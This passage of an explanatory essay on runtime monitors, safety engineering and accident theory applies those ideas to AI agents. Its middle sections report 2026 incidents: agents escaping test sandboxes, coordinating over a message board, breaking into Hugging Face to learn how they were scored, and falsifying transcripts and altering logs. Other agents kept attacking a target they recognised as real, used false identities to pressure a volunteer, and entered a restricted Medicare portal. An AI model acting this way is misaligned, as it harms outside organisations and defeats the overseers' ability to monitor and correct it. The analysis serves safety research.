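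A monitor cannot, however, enforce a rule that every customer who pays must eventually receive the service. No matter how long the customer has waited, the seller might still deliver, so the monitor can never detect a violation. It can enforce a weaker rule, for instance that after a payment the seller may do nothing except deliver, but a seller who stops altogether obeys that rule without delivering the service.

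The word "safety" is misleading here because it has little to do with danger. "Never print the letter q" is a safety property. "The emergency pumps must eventually start" matters much more, but it is not a safety property, and a monitor that can only stop a program cannot enforce it.

Adding a deadline makes a violation definite but does not always make the rule enforceable. Suppose that no user may wait more than ten seconds for a file. This rule is a safety property, because a violation is detectable as soon as the ten seconds have passed. However, the monitor can stop the program but not the clock, so it cannot prevent the violation. Schneider points out that it could enforce a limit counted in program steps, because a stopped program takes no more steps. Stopping the program would still leave the user without the file.

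Secrecy is also hard for a monitor to enforce, because whether a message gives away a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor can observe only what the program does send. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on messages after reading a file, but this also blocks harmless messages. A stricter rule always protects at least as well as the original. However, a monitor that allows nothing enforces every safety property and makes the program useless.

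*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends these results to AI agents, using the example of an assistant that can send emails and transfer money. Its monitor can exactly enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient because it only has to keep a running total. If the limit is \$500 and the assistant has already sent \$450, the monitor allows a transfer of \$50 and blocks one of \$80. It can also stop the assistant from sending anything more after the user withdraws permission. Both limits hold regardless of what the assistant is trying to do.

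### Stopping before the edge

"Never drive over the edge of the cliff" is also a safety property, since the violation happens at a definite moment. But a car cannot stop instantly, so a monitor that intervenes only at that moment is too late. Control engineers therefore look for a safe set, a collection of states that the machine can always stay inside. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of one way to do this, describes the goal as an invariant set, meaning that a system that starts inside the set never reaches the bad states outside it.

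For the car, the state consists of its speed and its distance from the edge. If it is travelling at speed $v$, can brake at a rate $a$, and keeps going for a delay $\tau$ before the brakes take effect, then the distance it needs is

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the delay is half a second, it covers 10 metres before it starts to slow down and another 40 while braking at 5 m/s². The monitor therefore has to intervene at least 50 metres from the edge. With a delay of 2 seconds, this minimum rises to 80 metres.

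| Speed | Distance needed with a 0.5 s delay | Distance needed with a 2 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 30 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 80 m |
| 30 m/s | 105 m | 150 m |

A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from the edge, is still on solid ground and has broken no rule, but no driver or monitor can stop it from going over. A monitor therefore has to keep the machine within a smaller set of states than those in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses separate symbols for the safe set and the control invariant set, the states from which some available action can always keep the machine inside the safe set.

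The monitor does not have to wait for the last possible moment and then brake as hard as it can. In the method of control barrier functions, engineers define a margin $h$, such as the car's distance from the edge minus the distance it needs to stop. They then limit how fast the margin may shrink. A common form of the limit is

$$h_{\text{next}} \geq (1 - \gamma)\,h_{\text{now}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the margin is 10 metres and $\gamma$ is 0.2, the car may use up at most 2 metres of it in the next step, and less in each step after that. The driver can do almost anything far from the edge, and the monitor takes more control as the car gets closer. A smaller $\gamma$ makes it intervene earlier and more gently.

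The monitor doesn't need to predict where the driver wants to go, but it does have to allow for what the driver might do before the brakes take effect. The distances above assume that the speed stays constant during the delay. If the driver could accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time, the 50 metres become 57, and the 80 metres become 114. Without a prediction, a slow monitor has to add more distance than a fast one because it must allow for the worst the driver could do over a longer delay.

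The monitor also relies on a prediction about the car. On a wet road the brakes might manage only 2.5 m/s², and with the half-second delay the car needs 90 metres to stop instead of 50. A monitor set for a dry road would act 40 metres too late. The mistake would resemble the one on Ariane 5, where engineers relied on a limit that had held under earlier conditions.

The method also needs a state that the machine can safely stay in. A car can usually stand still, but a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and Ariane's guidance units caused the loss of the rocket by shutting down. The designer of a monitor for machines like these has to provide a fallback, such as emergency cooling or a simpler controller.

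### Actions that cannot be undone

Software often has an advantage over the car, because a program can wait while its next action is checked. A two-second check delays the program by two seconds, but in that time a car at 20 m/s would travel 40 metres. *Sapien* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that uses this advantage. Before the agent starts a task, a language model writes a set of rules for it, based on the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. The monitor checks each tool use the agent proposes and carries it out only if the rules allow it. Otherwise it tells the agent that the proposal was refused, so that the agent can correct itself.

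The order of check and action matters because some actions can't be undone. Nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it, so any check after that is too late. But if a program deletes a file that has a backup, a slower monitor or a person who reads the log the next morning can still restore it.

A system can sometimes make an action reversible for a while by holding it back. Ray considers the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. This rule is not a safety property, and a monitor that must allow or refuse each payment at once cannot enforce it. The monitor may send money that can't be recovered if no confirmation comes, or block a payment that the customer would have confirmed a minute later. A monitor that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives avoids both problems.

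Delaying actions therefore lets a monitor enforce more rules, but not every action can wait. A bank can hold a large transfer overnight without much trouble. A stockbroker that held every order overnight would lose its customers, so a firm like Knight Capital needs an automatic check that works in a fraction of a second.

### What the monitor needs

First, the monitor has to see every relevant action. Schneider notes that the rule about files and messages works only if the monitor recognises every way of reading a file and sending a message, and some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. The program must also be unable to change the monitor's records, even by accident. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another monitor for AI agents, warns that the description of an agent's tool may leave out side effects. The monitor's designers therefore also examine a tool's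 source code and what the tool does in trial runs.

Second, the monitor must be able to block the action in time. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In a reactor, a monitor can stop the chain reaction but can only observe the decay heat. Knight Capital's account limit did not meet this condition because it had no connection to the software that sent the orders.

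The third condition is that the rule must cover the harm. This was easy in the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, where the harm was a single labelled instruction. In practice, an action may be harmful only in combination with others. Knight's faulty server sent ordinary orders, and the damage came from their number. ToolGuardian is designed to catch some such cases by blocking tool uses that look reasonable individually but together put confidential data at risk.

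Other rules depend on meaning. Ray's assistant may email personal information only to people on an approved list, and no simple count can show whether a message contains personal information. The monitor has to use a judge, such as another AI model, which will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 emails, of which 10 break the rule, and the judge misses 1 per cent of violations and wrongly blocks 2 per cent of harmless emails. It will probably catch all 10 violations, but will also block about 200 harmless emails. A more lenient judge would block fewer harmless emails but miss more violations. Ray shows that for a fixed source of emails, no method of judging that uses the same information can avoid this tradeoff. He adds that the figures may change once the monitor is in use, because an agent that has been refused may then propose actions unlike those the judge was tested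 on.

Writing the rule takes foresight, though less than listing every accident would. The daily limit on transfers applies whether the assistant misreads an invoice, pays the same bill twice or has a fault that nobody has described. The designer had to foresee only that too much money might leave the account. But the designer considered only transfers, so the limit doesn't stop the assistant from accepting a \$50,000 contract by email.

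## What do accidents with AI agents add?

Unlike a reactor or a power grid, an AI agent can look for a way past a barrier. Until the summer of 2026, writers who applied accident theory to AI had few accidents involving agents to study. In July, two AI companies and a British government institute each discovered that agents under test had attacked real computer systems or tried to deceive real people. In September, the Australian government learned that another agent had entered a restricted health portal.

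### Perrow's theory applied to AI

Perrow expected system accidents wherever a system is complex and tightly coupled, and several writers have argued that AI is both. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argued in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018) that even a narrow AI application often belongs to a network of opaque, tightly coupled systems. He expected failures that would spread quickly and be hard to contain, or even to detect in time.

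In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) expected AI systems to become so common that they would interact directly with one another, and concluded that a normal accident was only a matter of time. Like Perrow's own claim, their prediction has no date, but the mechanism they proposed is plausible. At OpenAI in 2026, more than a thousand agents that were supposed to work separately began to cooperate.

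Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) also discuss Perrow, in the part of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* on the organisations building AI. They accept that accidents in complex systems are hard to avoid, but draw on research into high-reliability organisations and recommend a strong safety culture and several layers of defence.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) combines the two traditions by considering how organisations change over time. An organisation may start out disciplined but drift from its written procedures while nothing goes wrong. When an emergency suddenly demands close coordination, its staff can no longer provide it. Williams and Yampolskiy also reviewed 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found some malicious intent in only 8, so most of the failures on record at the time were accidents.

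They assumed that the harm AI does is "limited to power that we put directly in their control". That was a fair description of most AI systems in 2021, but in July 2026, OpenAI's agents used passwords and internet access that nobody had given them.

### Searching for a gap

Perrow's accidents depend on coincidence, but an agent that fails by one route may try another, including some that the designers never thought of.

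Suppose a barrier has a gap that an agent finds once in 1,000 independent tries. If $N$ agents each try once, and each has a chance $q$ of finding the gap, the chance that at least one finds it is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^N = 1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 0.70$$

for 1,200 agents. This is not an estimate of the risk in any real system. Nobody has measured $q$ for the barriers in the 2026 cases, and copies of the same model hardly make independent tries. If they all tend to try the same things, 1,200 agents might amount to only 100 different tries, and the chance drops to about 10 per cent.

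Communication between agents has the opposite effect. Suppose there is a second, equally good barrier behind the first. An agent working alone has to find both gaps, which it does one time in a million, so the chance that any of the 1,200 succeeds is about 0.12 per cent. But if the first agent to pass the first barrier can tell the others how, they can all start from the second, and the chance becomes $0.70 \times 0.70$, or about 49 per cent. Engineers who multiply the failure rates of two barriers assume that each attempt starts at the first barrier. That assumption is false when agents share what they find, even if the barriers have nothing in common.

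When $q$ is small, $P$ depends almost entirely on the product $qN$. Training that makes half the agents refuse to look for a gap reduces $P$ from 70 to 45 per cent, because the other 600 still try. A safeguard that makes each agent a hundred times less likely to find the gap reduces $P$ from 70 to about 1 per cent, but running a hundred times as many agents brings it back to 70 per cent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

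OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program and bring back a piece of secret text as proof. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the agents worked in sandboxes, which OpenAI expected to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The sandboxes had one opening, an internal service from which agents could install software, and OpenAI's designers assumed that agents would use it only for that.

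The assumption had already failed by May. The technical report that OpenAI published with its summary gives the following sequence:

1. By 26 May some agents in training had reached the internet without permission and were leaving messages for one another. An internal team noticed both at about that time.
2. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the software service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
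3. Late on 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out the service. OpenAI took it offline the next day, cancelled the access the agents had gained, and made repairs. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or realise how much it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July.
4. On 8 July agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
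5. On 16 July Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.
6. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected the activity to Hugging Face.

OpenAI therefore made the connection nine days after the attack began and 55 days after its agents first reached the internet. It began to stop the tests on 19 July, then blocked the sandboxes' outgoing connections and removed the software service. By 25 July it had shut down all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

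The attack on Hugging Face had largely died down by then. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour together with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR does not know why so many ended then.

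Most of the agents already had the secret text they needed. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not improve their scores. A designer could have listed theft or sabotage as a hazard and still not have anticipated that an agent would attack another company to learn how it would be scored.

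This written reasoning gave investigators a running account of why the system did what it did, which they never had at Three Mile Island. The record was not fully reliable, because agents had falsified some entries in over 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only in small trials that were easy to notice. They also altered some logs, but METR did not see them change the records from which the transcripts came. Schneider's condition that a program must not be able to change its monitor's records was therefore only partly met.

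METR's investigation had limits too. Three people spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They mostly studied the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. The main evidence for the warnings before 7 July and the response afterwards is OpenAI's own account.

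### Three other cases

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises, run with an outside firm, Irregular, in which an agent has to find hidden text on a fictional company's network. Anthropic expected the test machines to have no internet connection and told the agents so, but the machines were online because the two firms had misunderstood each other. In six runs, agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

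Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The two organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed nothing. In the most serious incident, an agent recognised in all four runs that its target was real and carried on. In another, an agent published a harmful package in a public software library. The library automatically removed it after an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. In the third, the agent concluded that its target was real and stopped by itself.

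The review covered 141,006 runs, so the six make up about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had a 4 per cent chance of finding any of them. Anthropic found the six because it reviewed a very large number of runs and knew what to look for.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, expected its sandboxes to protect its other systems, and according to its *Incident Report*, they did. But AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It assumed that the agents would not use the connection against real people. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software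 project.

The volunteer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no resulting harm to anyone. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs. Those runs were not independent, because some agents reused accounts and materials that earlier ones had left online, so the figure of about one in five is not a reliable rate. OpenAI had a similar problem on 19 July, when agents based on another model regained access using material left over from the earlier activity. Switching off an agent therefore does not necessarily end the accident, because later agents may use what it left behind.

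Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines, not taking a hacking test, when it was refused some of the data. Restrictions on an old government portal should have kept outsiders from non-public statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health system, but the agent entered the portal anyway and copied statistics and internal files. The government believes the agent did not reach any personal data.

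Australia's Prime Minister said the agent accessed the Medicare portal on 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing what its models had done in training. It took another 30 days to tell the government, by emailing a general address that staff checked once a day. Since OpenAI found the access only in that review, it seems to have ended only when the agent's task did.

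In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now monitors its models live during tests, and that this had allowed it to tell New South Wales within 48 hours about another improper access. In November the Australian government called the disclosure of the Medicare case inadequate and accepted all the recommendations of an urgent review, including compulsory reporting. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent had not broken any existing law, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

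### Bad configuration or a deeper limit?

One reading of these cases is that people set up tests badly and can set them up better. The other is that a sufficiently capable agent will eventually get past almost any boundary people can build that still lets it do useful work.

| Case | Evidence for bad configuration | Evidence for a deeper limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Some tasks were impossible, normal safeguards were off, and an alert did not stop the test | Agents got past a tested sandbox through previously unknown flaws, and did so again after repairs |
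| Anthropic | The machines had an internet connection that nobody knew about | One model continued after recognising that its target was real |
| AISI | Internet access was on, filters were off, and some instructions were wrong | Some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI introduced live monitoring only later | An ordinary research task led to the intrusion |

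The Anthropic case most clearly supports the first reading. Anthropic's agents found an open connection and used basic techniques, and the company regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a model failure. It also notes that only its newest model stopped. This is encouraging, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is weak evidence because the three models faced different situations.

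Configuration mattered a great deal at OpenAI too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved. Removing the impossible tasks might have prevented most of the activity, although METR points out that impossible tasks are not always easy to identify.

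OpenAI also found afterwards that the instructions and software surrounding its public ChatGPT models could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise its systems during the test. It says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This second claim may partly reflect hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Monitors that detect the behaviour seen last July could still miss other kinds of behaviour.

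The best evidence for a deeper limit is what happened after the repairs of early July. OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about, much as Knight Capital fixed the one trading desk behind its earlier loss. Agents were on the internet again by another route within about a day of the tests restarting. Repairing a known fault in a reactor valve makes the next accident less likely, and nothing in the reactor then looks for a different fault. Repairing one gap in a sandbox may have much less effect if hundreds of agents keep searching for others.

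OpenAI does not choose between the readings. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that alignment, meaning how far a model's behaviour matches what people intend, had failed as much as security had. The technical report calls for several independent controls and advises against assuming that any one of them is fully robust.

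Bad configuration explains more of the four cases, but agents may make it more dangerous. Every large organisation makes mistakes in setting up its systems, and most of these mistakes do no harm for years because nothing exposes them. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the live connection, but the agents did. If agents regularly find such mistakes, designers can no longer count on them going undiscovered.

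The cases are also far from proving that people cannot contain capable agents. AISI's sandboxes held, although this was a weak test because no agent tried to leave them. OpenAI's sandbox was connected to a complicated piece of software that had its own internet access. None of the four incidents involved an agent escaping from a computer with no outside connection. Such a computer would be much harder to escape, but also much less useful for testing agents whose work depends on the internet.

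The Medicare case undermines one version of the first reading, that agents attack outside systems only when someone has given them a hacking task. It provides less evidence about containment inside a laboratory, because the barrier that failed belonged to the portal's owner.

### Have AI companies become used to warning signs?

The eight weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening do not fit Perrow's theory very well. The hidden connection between supposedly separate agents was the kind of interaction he had in mind. But in his theory tight coupling leaves operators no time to intervene, and OpenAI had several opportunities. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Vaughan's normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept warning signs, may explain this better.

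Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies are prone to exactly this. They take four mechanisms from the research on organisational failure:

- Production pressure makes people who want to slow down prove that there is a danger.
- Earlier success gives false assurance, because people treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
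- Structural secrecy keeps information from the people who could act on it, simply because an organisation divides its work among departments.
- Independent oversight weakens as regulators and companies grow closer.

Barkett and colleagues illustrate these with Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software responded to faulty sensor data by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Barkett and colleagues see the same arrangement in AI, where companies write, apply and enforce most of their own safety policies. They also point to commercial and national competition, the use of test scores as evidence of safety, and safety researchers who resigned publicly.

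The comparison is reasonable, but it is an argument by analogy, and all three of its historical cases ended in disaster. To judge how much the four mechanisms raise the risk, one would also need to know how often they occur in organisations that have no disaster. Suppose one organisation in 100 has a disaster, and all of those show the mechanisms. If 80 per cent of the others show them too, an organisation with the mechanisms has a 1.2 per cent chance of disaster, barely above the average of 1 per cent. If only 5 per cent of the others do, the chance is about 17 per cent. These figures are invented, and Barkett and colleagues give no real ones. They cite a review of 33 studies that found such dynamics in every industry it examined, but if the mechanisms are that common, their presence in AI companies is weaker evidence of risk.

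Three Mile Island is also an awkward example for Barkett and colleagues. They blame the accident on a culture of informal workarounds, but the operators who cut back the emergency cooling were following their training.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that "consistency is not proof", and that the resignations and policy changes they describe might equally come from organisations that are learning. To distinguish learning from the normalization of deviance, they suggest comparing successive versions of companies' safety policies. The changes should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and make the wording more permissive if they are normalizing deviance. They leave this comparison to future research.

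The 2026 incidents provide some more direct evidence, but it is mixed. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved, much as the AEC let reactors outgrow their containments. This is close to false assurance from earlier success. At OpenAI, responders knew about the message board in June, but the leaders of the July response did not, which fits structural secrecy. OpenAI's report does not explain why the staff on call let the test continue on 27 June. They may have become used to such alerts or simply misjudged one. Anthropic, by contrast, began searching its records two days after OpenAI's disclosure and published its findings a week later, which looks more like learning.

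There is also a little evidence on the fourth mechanism. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it depends on companies for access to their models and records. METR says it knew while preparing its report that the report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that this concern influenced some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions.

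## What can designers do about harms they cannot list?

Charles Perrow ended *Normal Accidents* by weighing how bad a technology's accidents could be against how costly it would be to do without the technology. On that basis, he advised abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and restricting genetic engineering and some kinds of shipping, where the benefits were large or improvements were difficult. He was willing to tolerate most other dangerous systems, including chemical plants, aircraft and mines, as long as people made fairly cheap improvements.

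People can follow this advice without listing the possible accidents, but someone has to judge how bad the worst one could be, which is also hard. In his book, which came out in 1984, Perrow had been ready to tolerate the chemical industry. That December, gas from a pesticide factory in Bhopal killed thousands of people. Giving up a technology can also do harm, for instance if a country closes its nuclear reactors and burns more coal.

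Dulac and colleagues, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, think Perrow gave up too early, because the only remedy he considered was redundancy, which makes a system more complex. Some alternatives are modest, such as colour-coded wires and plugs that fit only the right socket. Such plugs might have prevented some of the miswiring in the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer.

Dulac and colleagues accept that complex, tightly coupled designs often do more than simple ones, or do it more efficiently. How much performance to give up for simplicity is what Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called a "trans-scientific" question. Engineers can supply facts, but the answer also depends on moral and political judgement.

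### Keeping less of the dangerous material

In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. A temporary pipe had given way and released a cloud of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz asked why the plant held so much of it. Only a small part of the cyclohexane reacted on each pass, so a large amount had to keep circulating. A more efficient process would have needed less, and a leak from any cause would have been smaller. Kletz put the idea into the title of a 1978 article, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak".

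Trevor Kletz's approach, inherent safety, has four main methods: hold less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it at a lower temperature or pressure, and simplify the plant. The gas that leaked at Bhopal was methyl isocyanate, which the factory made only to turn into pesticide. The factory stored tens of tonnes of it. If it had used the chemical as fast as it was made, very little could have escaped.

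In the earlier formula, inherent safety reduces the damage $d$ for every accident, including $d_u$ for the unlisted ones. Removing a hazardous chemical from a plant prevents it from leaking in any accident, while a containment building helps only if it survives the accident.

Storing less of a hazardous material can reduce risk by less than it seems to. Suppose a factory uses one tonne of a toxic liquid a day. It can take 40 tonnes every 40 days or 2 tonnes every other day. The smaller tank needs 20 times as many deliveries. If every delivery has the same chance of an accident that empties the whole tank, the average amount leaked per year is the same, because the smaller tank leaks a twentieth as much 20 times as often. But no single accident can release more than 2 tonnes from the smaller tank, and a town may be able to cope with several small leaks but not with one huge one.

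A safer substitute may also do a different kind of harm. Chlorofluorocarbons replaced poisonous refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. They were inherently safer if a kitchen refrigerator leaked, but they damaged the ozone layer.

### Adding slack

Air traffic control shows how designers can reduce coupling without removing the hazard. According to Dulac and colleagues, it divides the sky into sectors, handles take-off, cruising and arrival separately, and reserves some airspace for particular kinds of aircraft. The spacing between aircraft gives people time to correct a mistake.

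The time that the distance between two aircraft gives a controller to correct an error depends on their directions of flight. A common minimum distance for aircraft at the same height is 5 nautical miles. If one aircraft follows another and is 30 knots faster, it closes that gap in 10 minutes, which is long enough for a controller to notice, call the pilot and repeat the instruction. If the two are flying towards each other at 480 knots each, they close it in 19 seconds. Controllers therefore also assign different heights to aircraft flying in opposite directions.

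Spacing between aircraft helps whatever the cause of a mistake, whether a pilot has misheard an instruction or an instrument is wrong. But wider spacing means fewer aircraft can use a route. If aircraft fly in a line at 480 knots, 5 nautical miles apart, 96 pass a given point each hour. Doubling the gap reduces that to 48.

### Working back from the loss

Leveson also developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for analysing designs. Kim and Lundteigen say its main aim is to identify unsafe control actions and derive safety constraints, the rules a system must keep. A control action is any command that changes what the system does. Because STPA treats accidents as failures of control, analysts can use it to find dangers even where every part works, as in the Mars Polar Lander.

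STPA has four steps. Suppose a shop wants an AI agent to answer customers and issue refunds.

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The shop might lose money, or a customer might not get money the shop owes. The matching hazards are paying a refund that nobody is owed and withholding one that somebody is. A constraint follows, that refunds on an order must never add up to more than the customer paid.
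2. **Draw the control structure.** A manager sets the refund policy and can suspend the agent. The agent sends refund commands to the payment system, which moves the money. Information comes back from the customer, the order database and the payment system's confirmations.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command and asks about four ways in which it could be unsafe, as in the table below.
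4. **Find out how each could happen.** The analyst looks for situations in which the agent, or whoever gives the command, would have a reason to do the wrong thing.

| The command "issue a refund" is unsafe if | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | A customer has returned a broken kettle and gets nothing |
| The agent gives it when it should not | The shop has already refunded the order |
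| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The refund goes out before the customer's own payment has cleared |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | During a product recall, the agent keeps paying after the manager has ended the scheme |

In the second row, problems can arise without anything breaking. A confirmation from the payment system might arrive late, so the agent treats the refund as failed and tries again. A customer might write by email and by chat, so two copies of the agent handle the same order. Someone might also put text in a message that the agent mistakes for an instruction from the manager.

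The shop could fix each cause separately, but it would do better to have the payment system enforce the constraint from step 1 by adding up all refunds on an order and refusing any that would push the total above the price. This also stops double refunds from causes the analyst never found. Similarly, if the agent normally pays out \$80,000 a day, a daily limit of \$100,000 caps the loss from any cause. But a recall might triple the legitimate refunds, and the limit would then withhold money from customers. The analyst would notice that conflict because withholding refunds is also on the list of hazards.

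The number of questions in step 3 grows slowly. A system with 20 commands has 80 rows to fill in, while a system of 1,000 parts has nearly half a million pairs of parts. Step 4 has no such limit, so an analyst can still miss causes. Leaving out a command is a more serious mistake. For example, the shop's agent also writes messages and might promise a customer a new sofa, which an analysis of refunds alone would not cover.

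An analyst applying STPA to OpenAI's July 2026 test could have begun with the loss "our agents damage somebody else's systems", without needing to guess that agents would try to learn how a scorer worked. But the analysis would have had to cover requests sent through the software service, which OpenAI's designers had assumed agents would use only to install software.

### Does STPA find more than older methods?

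Older methods often start from failures. In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts go through the parts and ask how each could break. A fault tree starts from an accident, as STPA does, but traces it back to combinations of failures and other events. In a HAZOP study, a team goes through a plant with guide words such as "no" or "more", asking, for example, what would happen if a pipe carried more liquid than usual.

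The *STPA Primer*, a guide to the method, claims that STPA finds every cause the other techniques find, and more. A single cause that another method found and STPA missed would disprove this claim. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, compared STPA with several other methods for the digital controls of nuclear plants and concluded that no single method, in its current form, was suited to all the hazards such controls might have. EPRI and Sandia National Laboratories then combined STPA with fault trees.

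That does not quite refute the Primer, because fault trees also help analysts judge which dangers matter most, which is a different task from finding causes. But it suggests that engineers who need risk estimates cannot rely on STPA alone. Gibson (2022), in *Risk informed design*, a set of EPRI slides, calls STPA efficient and proven, and mentions several workshops and experiments. EPRI uses STPA in its own procedure, so its assessment is not neutral.

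Two other assessments consider how well the method suits nuclear plants. In 2014, VTT, a Finnish research centre, reviewed and briefly compared STPA, fault trees, failure mode analysis and HAZOP. A document from the US regulator, the NRC, argues that STPA could simplify the review of digital controls because it connects the analysis closely to the regulations. That would help an inspector, but it is not evidence that STPA finds more accidents.

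A fair trial would give separate teams the same design and the same number of hours, without telling them about accidents that had already happened to it. Even then, a longer list would not prove much, since a team can pad a list by splitting one cause into five. It would be more useful to know how many hazards every team had missed. If two teams work independently, a formula from wildlife surveys gives a rough estimate of the total number $N$:

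$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of hazards each team found, and $m$ is the number both found. If one team finds 60 hazards, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists, the total is about 75. The teams have found 70 between them, so about five are missing. The estimate will usually be too low because some hazards are hard for everybody to see, just as some inputs were hard for many of the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A hazard that neither team could have found does not affect $n_1$, $n_2$ or $m$, so the estimate cannot account for it.

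### Limits on AI agents

The simplest way to apply inherent safety to an AI agent is to give it fewer permissions. A refund agent with no access to card numbers cannot leak them. OpenAI restricted its training environments in a similar way after the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its most advanced models now train in sandboxes inside virtual machines, on a cluster with no internet connection.

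OpenAI also deploys models in stages, from research to use by employees to use by the public, and requires a safety review before each stage. In the second stage, employees can give the model access to the wider internet, internal messages and computer code, which makes it both more useful and more dangerous. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring.

Releasing a model in stages, like a software update, works only if faults appear while few people are using it. A model that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

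Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can undo some mistakes by returning to an earlier copy, but they cannot undo a break-in at another company. For such cases, OpenAI has built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each research project to have its own switch. The control would have made little difference in July, because several days passed before anyone understood that an order was necessary.

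### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Regulators of dangerous industries sometimes ask for a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to make this argument, so an inspector does not have to prove the system dangerous. Barkett and colleagues complain of the opposite arrangement, in which people who want to slow down must prove the danger.

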